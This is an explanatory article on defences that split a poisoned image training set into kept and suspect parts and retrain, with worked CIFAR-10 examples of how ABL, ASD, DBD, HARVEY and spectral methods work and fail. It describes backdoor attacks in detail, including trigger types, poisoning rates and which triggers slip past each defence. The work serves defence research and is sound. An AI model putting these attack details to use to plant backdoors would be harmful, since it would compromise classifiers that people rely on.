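# Splitting a poisoned training set and retraining: how the defence works and where it fails

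## What is a poisoned training set, and what does splitting it try to achieve?

An image classifier learns from labelled examples, such as photographs of cats labelled "cat". In data poisoning, an attacker alters part of the training set, or adds to it, to change what the model learns. One form of poisoning plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model gives inputs with the trigger the label the attacker chose (the target class) and handles other inputs normally.

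Split-and-retrain defences assume that the training set may contain poison and try to get a usable model out of it anyway. The defender divides the examples into a kept set, which the final model trains on with labels, and a suspect set, which the defender treats in some other way. Some methods finish the division and then train a fresh model, while others repeatedly redo the division as a single model trains.

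### A worked example

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and another 10,000 for testing. Suppose an attacker takes 2,500 training images from the nine classes other than cat, puts a tiny coloured square in the corner of each, and relabels them all "cat". The poisoning rate, the share of the training set that the attacker has altered, is then 5%. Because the set has only 5,000 real cat images, the altered images make up a third of those labelled "cat". Some studies report the rate for the whole set and others for the target class alone, and the two figures can differ greatly.

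Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels. When an image of a ship has a square in the corner and the label "cat", only the square points to that label. The same square appears in 2,500 images, always with the label "cat", so linking the two is an easy way to fit all of them. The model learns the ordinary task from the other 47,500 images, which have no square. The finished model can tell cats from ships, but it also classifies nearly anything with the square as a cat.

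This kind of mistake is harmless with a cat but can be dangerous with a road sign. In *BadNets*, the paper that introduced the attack, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier for US road signs that mistook a stop sign with a special sticker on it for a speed-limit sign.

### What the attacker and the defender control

The usual threat model (the assumptions about who can do what) lets the attacker manipulate training samples but not influence the training process, as in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026). In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who had seen neither the model nor the rest of the training data. Yet adding about 50 images to a face-recognition set of some 600,000 was enough to make the backdoor work more than 90% of the time. They had in mind an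 insider on a data-collection team. Attackers could also use public datasets. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public data that developers train on.

The defender has the whole training set, including the labels, and runs the training, but knows nothing about the attack, including whether there has been one. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) keeps strictly to this condition. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) relaxes it slightly by giving the defender ten images per class that are known to be clean, or a hundred in all for CIFAR-10. Someone still has to confirm that these seed samples are clean.

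The problem is different when the attacker does the training. Gu and colleagues studied this case, in which a customer outsources training to a service that returns a backdoored model. Splitting the training set cannot help this customer, because the customer does not train the model.

### The attacks that researchers test against

Six attacks recur in the literature on splitting. The details below are the ones Zhao and Wressnegger used on CIFAR-10.

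| Attack | What the attacker does to an image | Label |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Adds a fixed patch of 2 by 2 pixels | Changed to the target class |
| Trojan | Adds a patch of 3 by 3 pixels whose pattern comes from an optimisation procedure | Changed to the target class |
| Blend | Mixes a whole second picture (Hello Kitty) into the image at 10% opacity | Changed to the target class |
| WaNet | Bends the image slightly with a smooth warp | Changed to the target class |
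| IAB (input-aware backdoor) | Adds a pattern that a trained generator makes separately for each image | Changed to the target class |
| CLB (clean-label backdoor) | Adds faint noise, computed to mislead a classifier, and a patch, to images already in the target class | Left correct |

A patch is small and easy to see once someone knows where to look. A blended trigger faintly covers the whole image. A warp distorts the image without adding anything to it, and *WaNet* (2021), which introduced the method, found that people are poor at noticing it.

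The first five are dirty-label attacks, because the label no longer fits the picture. CLB is a clean-label attack, so its pictures still match their labels. NIST notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples but make a more realistic assumption, since outsiders can often submit data without controlling its label. In malware detection, for example, anyone can upload a file, but antivirus tools label it. For CLB, Zhao and Wressnegger altered half of the target class, again 2,500 images on CIFAR-10, while Gao and colleagues altered a quarter.

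WaNet and IAB were designed for an attacker who controls training. To fit the data-only threat model, both teams generated the poisoned images in advance and left training alone, so a defence that beats WaNet or IAB in these tests has beaten an adapted version of the attack. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) argues that fixed patterns remain the more realistic threat from an insider with access to the data, because triggers tailored to each input usually also require changes to the training algorithm.

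### What retraining gives back

Researchers report both clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model labels correctly. ASR is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class when they carry the trigger. It excludes images already in the target class, because a cat with a square in the corner should be labelled "cat" anyway. In the CIFAR-10 example, that leaves 9,000 test images.

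Gao and colleagues trained models on poisoned CIFAR-10 without a defence. Over six attacks, the models averaged 94.2% clean accuracy and 99.4% ASR. A defence cannot reasonably be expected to bring the ASR down to zero, because even a model without a backdoor makes mistakes. If such a model has 94% accuracy and its errors fall evenly on the nine wrong labels, it will label roughly 0.7% of non-cat images as cats. An ASR of about 1% is therefore close to the minimum for a defended model.

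Two further image collections appear often:

- GTSRB, photographs of German traffic signs, has 43 classes, 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images.
- Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of everyday objects and animals, with 100,000 training images and 10,000 test images, 64 pixels on a side.

Clean accuracy varies widely between datasets. Zhao and Wressnegger's undefended models reached about 97% on GTSRB but only about 57% on Tiny-ImageNet, so 57% can be a good result on Tiny-ImageNet.

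Contrary to a common misreading, backdoors usually do little damage to a model's accuracy, so retraining on clean data has very little to restore. A ResNet-18, the network in these tests, reaches about 94% on CIFAR-10 with or without the poison. The attacker wants accuracy to stay high because, in the scenario of Gu and colleagues, the customer checks the returned model on held-out images and rejects it if accuracy falls short. Their road-sign backdoors lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 1%. Retraining can bring the ASR down, but it can bring accuracy down too. The defence of Gao and colleagues, called ASD, took the CIFAR-10 averages from 94.2% accuracy and 99.4% ASR to 93.3% and 1.1%. When they left out the stage that recovers unusual but clean images for the kept set, accuracy reached only about 80%. Zhao and Wressnegger ran four earlier defences on a smaller network and found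 average accuracies between 69% and 87%, against 89.6% with no defence.

The apparent exception is a 30-class subset of ImageNet, a larger photo collection, where models defended with ASD ended at 82.7% accuracy and undefended models at 80.0%. But the defended models also trained for longer and by a different procedure, which could explain the gain even if removing the poison did not contribute.

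Some poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, aims to lower accuracy across the board. An early attack on spam filters used spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, so that the retrained filter began to block legitimate messages. This damage shows up in routine performance figures. Taking out the bad examples before training removes its cause, although NIST gives no figure for how much accuracy returns. One remedy NIST lists is to exclude any training example that lowers the model's accuracy when added. This test would be nearly useless against a backdoor, because an image with a square in the corner and a false "cat" label barely changes accuracy.

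### Why split, and how to judge a split

A defender could check every image by hand. At five seconds per image, CIFAR-10 would take one person about 70 hours, which is feasible. The face-recognition set that Chen and colleagues attacked would take about five months of full-time work, even though it is small by current standards. Checking by hand also fails in the cases that matter most, because a person may not notice a picture mixed in at 10% opacity, and a clean-label poison has the correct label.

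Another option is to train on everything and repair the finished model. Repair methods need clean data, typically around 5% of the training set according to *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025). For CIFAR-10 that means 2,500 images known to be clean, and a defender who could reliably find them would already have solved much of the problem. Even with 2,500 clean images, the repairs that Gao and colleagues tried did not work well. Fine-pruning, which deletes the parts of the network that stay inactive on clean images and then trains the rest a little further, left an average ASR of 75.8%. Neural attention distillation, which uses a briefly retrained copy of the model to correct the original, cut the ASR to 5.3% but lowered accuracy to 83.5%. Gao and colleagues were proposing a rival method, though they did search for each competitor's best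 settings. Splitting and repair can also be combined, as in the CLIP-guided method, which uses its split to supply the clean images that repair methods require.

Two measures describe how well a split has gone. Recall is the share of all the poisoned examples that land in the suspect set. Precision is the share of the suspect set that is in fact poisoned. Suppose the defender in the CIFAR-10 example sets aside 10,000 images and 2,450 of them are poisoned. Then:

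- recall is 2,450 out of 2,500, or 98%;
- precision is 2,450 out of 10,000, or 24.5%;
- the kept set holds 40,000 images, 50 of them poisoned, which is a residual poison rate of 0.125%.

For comparison, splitting the set by coin toss would give 50% recall and 5% precision, and the kept set would be as poisoned as the original.

Poison that stays in the kept set can plant the backdoor again, and 50 images is about as many as Chen and colleagues needed to plant one in a set fifteen times as large. Putting 7,550 clean images in the suspect set by mistake lowers accuracy, at least if the defender throws them away. Most methods try to keep as many clean images as they can, but *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* aims only for a kept set that covers enough of the information in the clean data.

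### Three decisions

Gao and colleagues describe defences of this kind in terms of three decisions: how to start the split, how to update it, and what to do with each part.

The defender first needs a guess about which images are suspicious. Most methods get it from a model in training, because poisoned data often behave differently from clean data early on, according to the survey of the field in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025). Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), one of the first such defences, trains for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and isolates the 1% of images that the model fits most closely. On CIFAR-10 that is 500 images, so even a perfect guess would catch only a fifth of the 2,500 poisoned images. Decoupling-based defence (DBD) first trains for 1,000 epochs without any labels, and ASD starts from its hundred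 seed samples. In Gao and colleagues' timings on CIFAR-10, the first stage took about 12 minutes for ABL, 83 minutes for ASD and more than eight hours for DBD.

A defence can split the training set once or update the split as the model improves. ABL splits it once, so an image put in the wrong group stays there. ASD splits the whole set again at every epoch, which gives it a chance to correct early mistakes.

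The last decision is mostly about what to do with the suspect set, since the kept set goes into ordinary training with its labels. Zhao and Wressnegger discard the suspect images. DBD and ASD remove the labels and let the model learn from the pictures alone, because in a dirty-label attack the false label ties the trigger to the target class. ABL trains the model to get the suspect images wrong so that it unlearns the backdoor. This choice determines how precise the split must be. A clean image in the suspect set is lost if the defender discards it, and damages the model if the model unlearns it. A defender who reuses the pictures without labels can tolerate a far larger suspect set. On CIFAR-10, ASD keeps the labels on only half of the images in the last 60 of its 120 epochs, and on far fewer before that, yet still reaches 93.3% accuracy.

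## What tells a poisoned example from a clean one?

To divide a training set, a defender needs a measurement that differs between poisoned and clean images. Raw pixels are little help. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, searched for outliers among the pixels of CIFAR-10 images and could not find the poison, although the same test worked on the features of a trained network. Photographs of cats vary so much that a small trigger, such as a square in the corner, is hard to detect from pixels alone. It is easier to detect after training because the square predicts the label, so the network learns to respond to it. Most methods therefore begin by training a model on the untrusted data, often a reference model that the defender uses for scoring and then discards.

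### Outliers in the model's features

A network passes an image through a series of layers, and each layer turns its input into a new list of numbers, called features or activations. The early layers respond to edges and colours. The last few hold the information the network uses to choose a label. In the CIFAR-10 example, the images labelled "cat" are a mixture of real cats and other things with a square in the corner. If the network uses different evidence to label each group "cat", their late features should differ too.

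Tran and colleagues look for this difference as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole set.
2. For each label, collect the feature vectors of all images with that label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which the vectors vary most (the top singular vector).
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network from scratch.

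The third step works because two separate groups stretch the data along the line between them. Let r be the poisoned share of the class and d the distance between the average clean vector and the average poisoned one. Along the line joining the two averages, the variance is the variance within the groups plus r(1 − r)d². When d is large enough, the r(1 − r)d² term dominates, and the direction of greatest variation points roughly from the clean group to the poisoned one. In one experiment with poisoned cars among the cats, the largest singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second rose only from 892 to 1,031.

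Tran and colleagues proved that the groups are separable in this way if d² is at least 6σ²/r, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If 5% of the class is poisoned, meeting this condition takes a gap of about 11 standard deviations between the averages. If a third is poisoned, as in the CIFAR-10 example, a little over four is enough. The method can succeed with a smaller gap, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary and the authors did not try to optimise the constant. Still, the condition shows that the poison must differ from the clean images by much more than the clean images differ among themselves, and that rarer poison needs a wider gap. The poison must also be a minority of its class, because the overall average lies closer to the larger group and the smaller group therefore gets the higher scores. At an even split, the scores no longer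 favour either group.

In the experiments, the attacker added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. The triggers were single pixels or small shapes. In most runs the method left at most a handful of poisoned images, and the retrained network's ASR was within about 1.5 percentage points of a clean-trained network's. The worst run left 57 of 250. The network in that run had learned the backdoor only partly, with an ASR of 74% before the defence, and a weakly learned trigger presumably leaves a weaker trace in the features. When the attacker doubled the number of poisoned images, the ASR before the defence rose to 90% and only seven of them remained afterwards.

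The defender sets an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the method removes one and a half times that number from every class, because the defender does not know which class is the target. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 images from each of ten classes, or 3,750 in total, of which at most 250 are poisoned. With a limit of 2,500, the number of poisoned images in the running example, it would remove 3,750 from each class, or three quarters of the training set.

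Activation clustering is a similar method. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reason that the network has to distinguish ordinary ships from cats, so a poisoned ship labelled as a cat should still have features close to those of other ships and far from those of real cats. Their method compresses the activations of the last hidden layer to ten numbers per image, then divides each class in two with k-means, which finds two centres and assigns each image to the nearer one.

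K-means finds two groups in any class, poisoned or not, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also points out. The defender therefore needs a further test to decide whether the smaller group is poison, and Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tried several. One test compares the sizes of the two groups. Clean classes tended to divide about evenly, while poisoned classes divided in proportion to the poison, but some clean classes split 70 to 30. The "cat" class in the running example would split 67 to 33, so size alone would not show whether it was poisoned. Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. The score was usually higher for poisoned classes, but for one class of road signs it was 0.09 with or without poison.

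The most reliable test was to train a new model without the doubtful group and have it classify the images in that group. The new model should label most real cats as cats and most ships with squares as ships. The test score is the number of images that get their given label divided by the number that get the most common other label, and a score below 1 is treated as a sign of poison. In the experiments, the score never exceeded 0.13 for poisoned groups and never fell below 3.5 for clean ones. The test requires another round of training for the groups being checked.

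On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, clustering the network's activations sorted 99.97% of images correctly when 10% of the data was poisoned, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method still worked when the digits 7, 8 and 9 were merged into one class to make the clean images more varied, and Tran and colleagues had similar success after merging cats and dogs into "pets". Ordinary variety within a class is therefore less of a problem than one might expect, probably because training doesn't require a network to separate cats from dogs when both carry the same label, though it does require the network to separate both from cars.

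Poisoned examples are harder to tell from clean ones when the trigger is subtle. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, the features of clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images overlap when the trigger is a single pixel. MNIST and the five-class road-sign set that Chen, Carvalho and colleagues used are much easier to classify than CIFAR-10, so near-perfect sorting on those two datasets is weak evidence about harder data.

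SPECTRE, a defence from 2021, tries to make a faint signature easier to detect. Poison inflates the average and the variances against which a spectral method measures outliers, so it looks less unusual than it is. SPECTRE uses robust covariance estimation, a way of estimating normal variation that a minority of extreme points cannot distort much. It also comes with a mathematical guarantee, discussed later. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it in an unusual setting, where the training set consists of a few synthetic images that summarise a larger one. SPECTRE picked out the poison well on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. On two sets of object photographs it did worse: it could not separate the poison on CIFAR-10, and its detection accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10. Better statistics cannot help much if the features of poisoned and clean examples overlap,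 and some attackers design their poison to cause that overlap.

### Loss that falls unusually early

The loss measures how badly a model's prediction fits an example's label. It is close to zero when the model gives the label a probability near one, and it grows as that probability falls. Training lowers the loss over the whole set, but faster for some examples than for others.

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss on clean and poisoned images. The loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones for every attack, and for six of them it was almost zero after two epochs. The other three took longer: SIG, a clean-label attack that overlays a faint wave pattern, and two attacks that manipulate features.

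A trigger is easier to learn than a category. Cats come in many poses and colours, and the network needs many epochs to fit the awkward ones, whereas a square used as a trigger never changes. Li and colleagues argue that attackers cannot easily avoid this, because a backdoor with a hard-to-learn trigger either fails or needs more poison. The loss on poisoned images also fell faster as the poisoning rate rose, so adding poison makes it easier to detect. Small amounts of poison are therefore harder to detect, and Li and colleagues note that some strong attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images.

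Li and colleagues give two reasons why it isn't enough to stop after five epochs and discard every image with a low loss. The loss on poisoned images falls quickly on average, but some still have a high loss at that point, possibly enough of them to plant the backdoor. If the defender waits longer, for instance beyond 20 epochs, many clean images also have a low loss.

Their defence, ABL, therefore tries to widen the difference during the early epochs. It replaces the loss ℓ of each example with

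sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

where γ is a threshold, set to 0.5. While ℓ is above 0.5, training proceeds normally and pushes it down. Once ℓ drops below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. Clean images should hover around the threshold, while poisoned ones, whose loss falls much faster, slip through it. At the end of this phase ABL isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss.

Isolating so few images keeps the suspect set precise as long as the poison makes up much more than 1% of the data. But Li and colleagues found that four of six attacks on CIFAR-10 reached nearly 100% ASR at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. That is 250 images, so at least half of the 500 that ABL isolates would be clean. ABL is also sensitive to the threshold. Li and colleagues report consistent results with 0.5, but Zhao and Wressnegger found that the best value depended on the attack. A threshold that is too low may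 fail to separate the poison, and one that is too high interferes with learning the clean images. In their comparison, they tried six values from 0 to 0.5 and used the best one for ABL, but a defender who does not know the attack could not make that choice.

### Why the loss signal reverses

Some defences look for poison among the images with the lowest loss and others among those with the highest. Both can work, because the loss depends on what the model has trained on.

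A poisoned example might be an image of a ship with a square in the corner and the label "cat". A model trained on the whole poisoned set has learned to associate the square with "cat", so it predicts "cat" and the loss is low. A model trained only on trusted images hasn't learned that association, so it predicts "ship" and the loss is high.

In a single experiment with BadNets, Gao and colleagues trained a model for 90 epochs with ASD, which uses only the labels in its kept set. Most clean images then had a loss near zero, while the poisoned ones had a high loss. When they trained a copy of the model for one epoch on the entire set, labels included, the loss of the poisoned images dropped to about zero. Some clean images had also started with a high loss because they were hard to recognise, but their loss fell much less. ASD uses the size of this drop to refine its split.

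A model can also give poisoned examples a higher loss than clean ones without using any trusted images. DBD first trains the model for a long stage without labels, so that its features reflect what the pictures show. It then fits only the final layer to the labels, for ten epochs. With these features, the label "cat" is easy to fit to a picture of a cat and hard to fit to a picture of a ship, even if the ship picture contains the trigger square.

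Treating low loss as a sign of poison works only if the trigger is easier to learn than the ordinary task. Treating high loss as the sign works only if the poisoned example's label is wrong and the model has not yet learned the backdoor. Clean-label poison has correct labels, so detecting it may take a comparison with an outside model. Even a dirty-label attack can include some correct labels. Zhao and Wressnegger chose the images to poison at random from all classes, so on CIFAR-10 about a tenth of them already belonged to the target class. They found that a few of these images kept a low loss under DBD and entered the kept set, and the model relearned the backdoor from them. Other poisoned images then get a lower loss too, so they look cleaner at the next split.

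Under either reading, a defender will also remove some clean images. Removing low-loss images discards easy ones, such as a typical cat facing the camera, while removing high-loss images discards those with odd angles or poor lighting. The odd ones are probably harder to replace, which fits the drop in ASD's accuracy without the stage that recovers them.

### Three formulas for the loss

Defences that split by loss disagree about which loss to use, and the choice matters less than some of the published comparisons suggest.

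For an image x, let p(k) be the probability that the model gives to class k, and let q(k) be the probability according to the label, which is 1 for the given class and 0 for every other. The standard loss is cross-entropy (CE):

CE = −Σ q(k) log p(k)

Only the term for the given label remains in the cross-entropy (CE), because q is zero for every other label. This gives CE = −log p, where p is the predicted probability of that label.

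Reverse cross-entropy (RCE) swaps the two distributions:

RCE = −Σ p(k) log q(k)

This would involve the logarithm of zero, so in practice a tiny number ε takes the place of zero. Let C = −log ε, which is a positive constant. The term for the given label is then −p log 1, or zero. Every other class contributes C times its probability, and the probabilities of the other classes add up to 1 − p. So

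RCE = C(1 − p)

RCE runs from 0, when the model gives the label a probability p of 1, to C, when p is 0. Because RCE is proportional to 1 − p, a cut at the halfway point, C/2, falls at p = 0.5. It separates examples by whether the model gives their label more or less than an even chance.

Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) is a weighted sum of the two:

SCE = α·CE + β·RCE

Symmetric cross-entropy comes from research on training with accidentally wrong labels, and both DBD and ASD use it to split the training set. For CIFAR-10, the usual weights are α = 0.1 on the cross-entropy term and β = 1 on the reverse cross-entropy term.

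CE, RCE and SCE depend on the image only through p, and all three fall as p rises, with slopes of −1/p, −C and −α/p − βC respectively. For a fixed model, the three losses therefore rank the images in the same order. A rule such as "take the 1% with the lowest loss" selects the same images whichever loss the defender uses. The splits can differ only when the defender cuts at a fixed loss value, because the same value corresponds to a different p for each loss.

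Suppose a reference model has learned the backdoor well, so that a low loss marks an image as suspect. Three images labelled "cat" get the following values, with natural logarithms and ε = 10⁻⁵, which makes C about 11.51:

| Image | p | CE | RCE | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship with a square in the corner | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Cat seen from behind | 0.30 | 1.20 | 8.06 | 8.18 |
| Cat in near darkness | 0.001 | 6.91 | 11.50 | 12.19 |

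The order of the images is the same in every column. Cutting RCE at C/2 (about 5.76) or SCE at 5.0 puts only the ship in the suspect set. Cutting CE at 5.0 also puts the cat seen from behind there, because a CE of 5.0 corresponds to p = 0.0067, so an image would be kept only if the model gave its label a probability below 0.7%. The CE cut that corresponds to p = 0.5 is log 2 (about 0.69), which would give the same split as RCE.

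An experiment by Zhao and Wressnegger gives little evidence for their claim that RCE separates poison from clean data better than other losses, because it compares unequal cut-offs. Their defence, HARVEY, trains a reference model to specialise in the backdoor and cuts its RCE at C/2. To test the choice of loss, they replaced RCE with CE and then with SCE, both cut at 5.0. Under the Blend attack, clean accuracy was 93.37% with RCE, 93.01% with SCE and 87.82% with CE. They attribute the lower accuracy with CE to a shortage of clean images in the kept set, but the CE cut falls at p = 0.0067, which would itself cause such a shortage. The SCE cut falls at a p of roughly 0.5, close to the RCE cut, and gave almost the same accuracy.

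The cut-offs may not explain every figure. Accuracy with SCE was 2.4 points lower than with RCE under BadNets and 3.7 points lower under WaNet, which are large drops for a small shift in the cut-off. HARVEY uses each split to train the model that makes the next one, so small differences could grow from round to round. The exact cut-off is also uncertain, because the paper gives ε as 10⁻⁵ but sets the threshold C/2 to 4.6052, which corresponds to ε = 10⁻⁴. With ε = 10⁻⁵, that threshold would put the cut-off at p = 0.6.

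Zhao and Wressnegger acknowledge that a different threshold would improve the result for SCE, but object that tuning it requires knowing which images are poisoned. Converting p = 0.5 into the equivalent threshold for another loss doesn't require that knowledge. RCE does have a practical advantage, because its range is fixed and its midpoint has an obvious meaning. It also makes histograms clearer, because CE crowds confident predictions near zero while RCE spreads the images evenly by probability. But this change of scale doesn't alter the order of the clean and poisoned images.

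RCE was also tried inside DBD, which always keeps the half of the data with the lowest loss. For a fixed model, switching to RCE should not have changed which examples were kept. Yet under the Blend attack, the share of poison in the kept half fell from 11.6% to 6.6%. The models must have differed between the two runs, perhaps because DBD keeps updating its split as it trains. The defence still failed, with an attack success rate of 96.8%.

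### How the prediction reacts to a changed image

The remaining signals come from altering each image and observing how the model's output changes. Some researchers have built defences on the assumption that the output changes more for poisoned images than for clean ones, and others on the assumption that it changes less.

D-ST, a defence from 2022, looks for images whose features are unusually sensitive to transformations such as rotation. A rotated ship is still recognisable as a ship, so the features of a clean image should change little. But the backdoor responds to a particular pattern. If rotation moves a trigger square out of its corner, the square may no longer activate the backdoor, in which case the features change sharply. The method assumes that the transformation disturbs the trigger more than the object, which is plausible for a patch in a fixed position but less so for a pattern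 that covers the whole image.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, instead use adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to the pixels computed to push the model away from its current answer. A change of at most 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale is usually enough to flip an ordinary network's prediction on a clean image. Zhao and Wressnegger expected a strongly learned trigger to resist such changes, since a square in the corner remains clearly visible and still points to "cat". Their defence, A-ABL, trains a model on the full set, perturbs every training image and removes those whose prediction does not flip.

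On CIFAR-10 this worked for BadNets and Trojan, the two attacks with fixed patches. It did not work for Blend or WaNet, whose poisoned images flipped as readily as clean ones and stayed in the kept set. The authors suggest that a faint trigger spread over the whole image is entangled with the image's content, so a perturbation that disturbs one disturbs the other. They also found that the patch attacks kept an ASR of 100% when only 1% of the data was poisoned, while Blend and WaNet became weaker. Resistance to perturbation seems to reflect how firmly the model has learned the trigger.

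Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mellivora Capensis*, also expect poisoned images to be more stable, but they report that this holds for Blend too. They overwrite a randomly placed patch of each image with adversarial noise and measure how far the model's predicted probabilities shift, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With 5% poison on CIFAR-10, most of the poisoned images from both BadNets and Blend had a low divergence, but so did some clean images.

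The two results on Blend may be compatible. A-ABL perturbs every pixel, so it can weaken the whole blended picture, whereas noise confined to a patch leaves the rest of the picture untouched. Pu and colleagues also mixed in their Hello Kitty image at 20% opacity, twice the 10% in the CIFAR-10 attacks described earlier, and a more visible trigger may be more stable. No experiment so far has varied these factors one at a time, so both explanations remain guesses.

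Pu and colleagues support their observation with a theorem, but its assumptions are far from the conditions they tested, so the evidence for the signal is their measurements. The theorem treats the network as a kernel regression, which predicts by averaging the labels of training examples and gives the most similar ones the most weight. A slightly perturbed poisoned image still resembles many other images with the same trigger, all labelled as the target class, so the average favours that class. However, the result holds as the number of poisoned images approaches the number of clean ones, and only 5% were poisoned in the experiments. The theorem also assumes that the trigger is a binary mask, in which each pixel either belongs to the trigger or does not. This describes a patch, but not a picture mixed in at partial opacity.

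The finished defence's performance is also indirect evidence, because the defence includes several further stages. On CIFAR-10, averaged over five attacks, Mellivora Capensis cut the ASR to 0.5% with an accuracy of 85.1%, compared with 87.1% for undefended models. On Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, it removed the backdoors completely, but accuracy fell from 94.1% to 70.2%. In the same tests, a defence built on D-ST's signal cut the ASR on CIFAR-10 to 1.2% for BadNets but left it at 98.5% for Blend. Its accuracy under Blend was also only 37%, so it may not have been performing at its best.

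A defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell in advance whether poisoned images will be more stable than clean ones, less stable or about the same. These methods are therefore designed to rely little on the first split. D-ST labels 20% of the images clean and 5% poisoned, and leaves the other 75% undecided. Pu and colleagues use the divergence only to pick out a few images that are probably clean, then have the model unlearn them to make the backdoor easier to isolate. A-ABL leaves Blend and WaNet poison in the kept set and trains the final model on adversarially perturbed images. With perturbations of up to 8 brightness steps, this training suppressed both backdoors, but it could not stop BadNets on its own.

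## How is a rough split refined?

A first split usually leaves some poison in the kept set and many clean images in the suspect set. Most of the methods below correct it by repeatedly training a model on the current split and rescoring the images. A better split produces a model that separates clean from poisoned images more clearly, which improves the next split. But a model trained on a bad split gives misleading scores, which can make the next split worse. Much of the detail in these procedures is meant to keep early mistakes from growing.

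### Growing the kept set from seed samples

ASD begins with a kept set of a hundred images and enlarges it as the model improves. For CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues used these steps:

1. Put ten seed samples per class into the kept set and the whole training set into the suspect set. Train the model on both, using labels only for the kept set.
2. Every five epochs, let the kept set grow by ten images per class. Fill the places with the images that have the lowest loss in their class. Continue until epoch 60.
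3. From epoch 60 to epoch 90, ignore the classes and keep the half of the whole training set with the lowest loss.
4. From epoch 90 to epoch 120, copy the model at every epoch and train the copy for one epoch on the whole training set, labels included. Add the images whose loss fell least to the kept set, throw the copy away and continue training the original.

The kept set grows slowly in the second step because a network trained on only a hundred images ranks the rest unreliably at first, and a large kept set built on those rankings would contain a lot of poison. At ten images per class every five epochs, the kept set holds only about 1,200 images by epoch 60, or 2.4% of the training set. When Gao and colleagues tried faster growth, accuracy rose sooner, but many poisoned images got in and the defence failed, especially against WaNet and CLB. The class quotas are needed because a small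 kept set could otherwise fill up with the easiest classes, and the model's accuracy would collapse.

Once the kept set is large, class quotas become risky because the defender has to fill them even when all the remaining images of a class look doubtful. In the running example, a third of the images labelled "cat" are poisoned, so a large quota for that class would include poisoned images once the easy cat images ran out. The third step therefore ranks all 50,000 images together. A poisoned image with a high loss then usually ranks below easy images of ships, frogs and trucks, and is left out.

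This still leaves out hard clean images, such as a cat in near darkness, because their loss is about as high as that of a poisoned ship. The fourth step separates the two by how quickly a model can learn them. The values below are invented, but they follow the SCE formula with the CIFAR-10 weights:

| Image labelled "cat" | Loss in the original model | Loss in the copy after one epoch | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
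| Typical cat | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cat in near darkness | 12.2 | 11.2 | 1.0 |
| Ship with a square in the corner | 12.2 | 0.2 | 12.0 |

The copy needs only one epoch to link the square to "cat", but few other images help it learn the dark cat, so the loss on that image barely falls. The typical cat's loss also falls little because it was already close to zero. Ranking images from smallest drop to largest therefore keeps the easy images and adds hard ones, while the poisoned images rank last. The defender uses a copy because this training would plant the backdoor in the original model. Gao and colleagues updated only the last three layers of the copy.

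The ASD paper checked the effect by tracking the 5,000 images with the highest loss, which it treated as the hard ones. Over the last 30 epochs, many more of these images entered ASD's kept set than DBD's, and both kept sets had similarly few poisoned images.

Gao and colleagues also removed the steps one at a time, after raising the poisoning rate of BadNets, Blend and WaNet from 5% to 20%. Without the warm-up in the first two steps, the split was close to random and the defence failed. Removing the third step lowered accuracy and raised the ASR. Without the fourth, accuracy only reached about 80%. The fourth step also works outside ASD, at least against BadNets. When Gao and colleagues added it to the final stage of DBD, they shortened that stage from 190 epochs to 25 and still reached an accuracy above 91% with an ASR below 4%.

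### Training a model to know the backdoor

ASD judges images with a model that has learned the clean data. HARVEY uses a model that has learned the poison. Zhao and Wressnegger argue that a backdoor is much easier to learn than the ordinary task, so a reference model that specialises in the backdoor should give more reliable scores. It also makes seed samples unnecessary. On CIFAR-10, the procedure runs as follows:

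1. Train a model on the whole set for 20 epochs. Put the half of the images with the lowest loss into the suspect set and the other half into the kept set, then discard the model.
2. Create a new reference model and train it for ten epochs on the suspect set.
3. For one epoch, make the reference model unlearn the kept set, by adjusting it so that its loss on those images rises.
4. Score the whole training set again. Images with an RCE below C/2 form the new suspect set, and the rest form the new kept set.
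5. Train the same reference model for ten more epochs on the half of the suspect set with the lowest loss, then repeat steps 3 and 4. Do this until the model has been through 20 rounds.
6. Score the final suspect set with the reference model saved after the first round. Move the images with a high loss back to the kept set.
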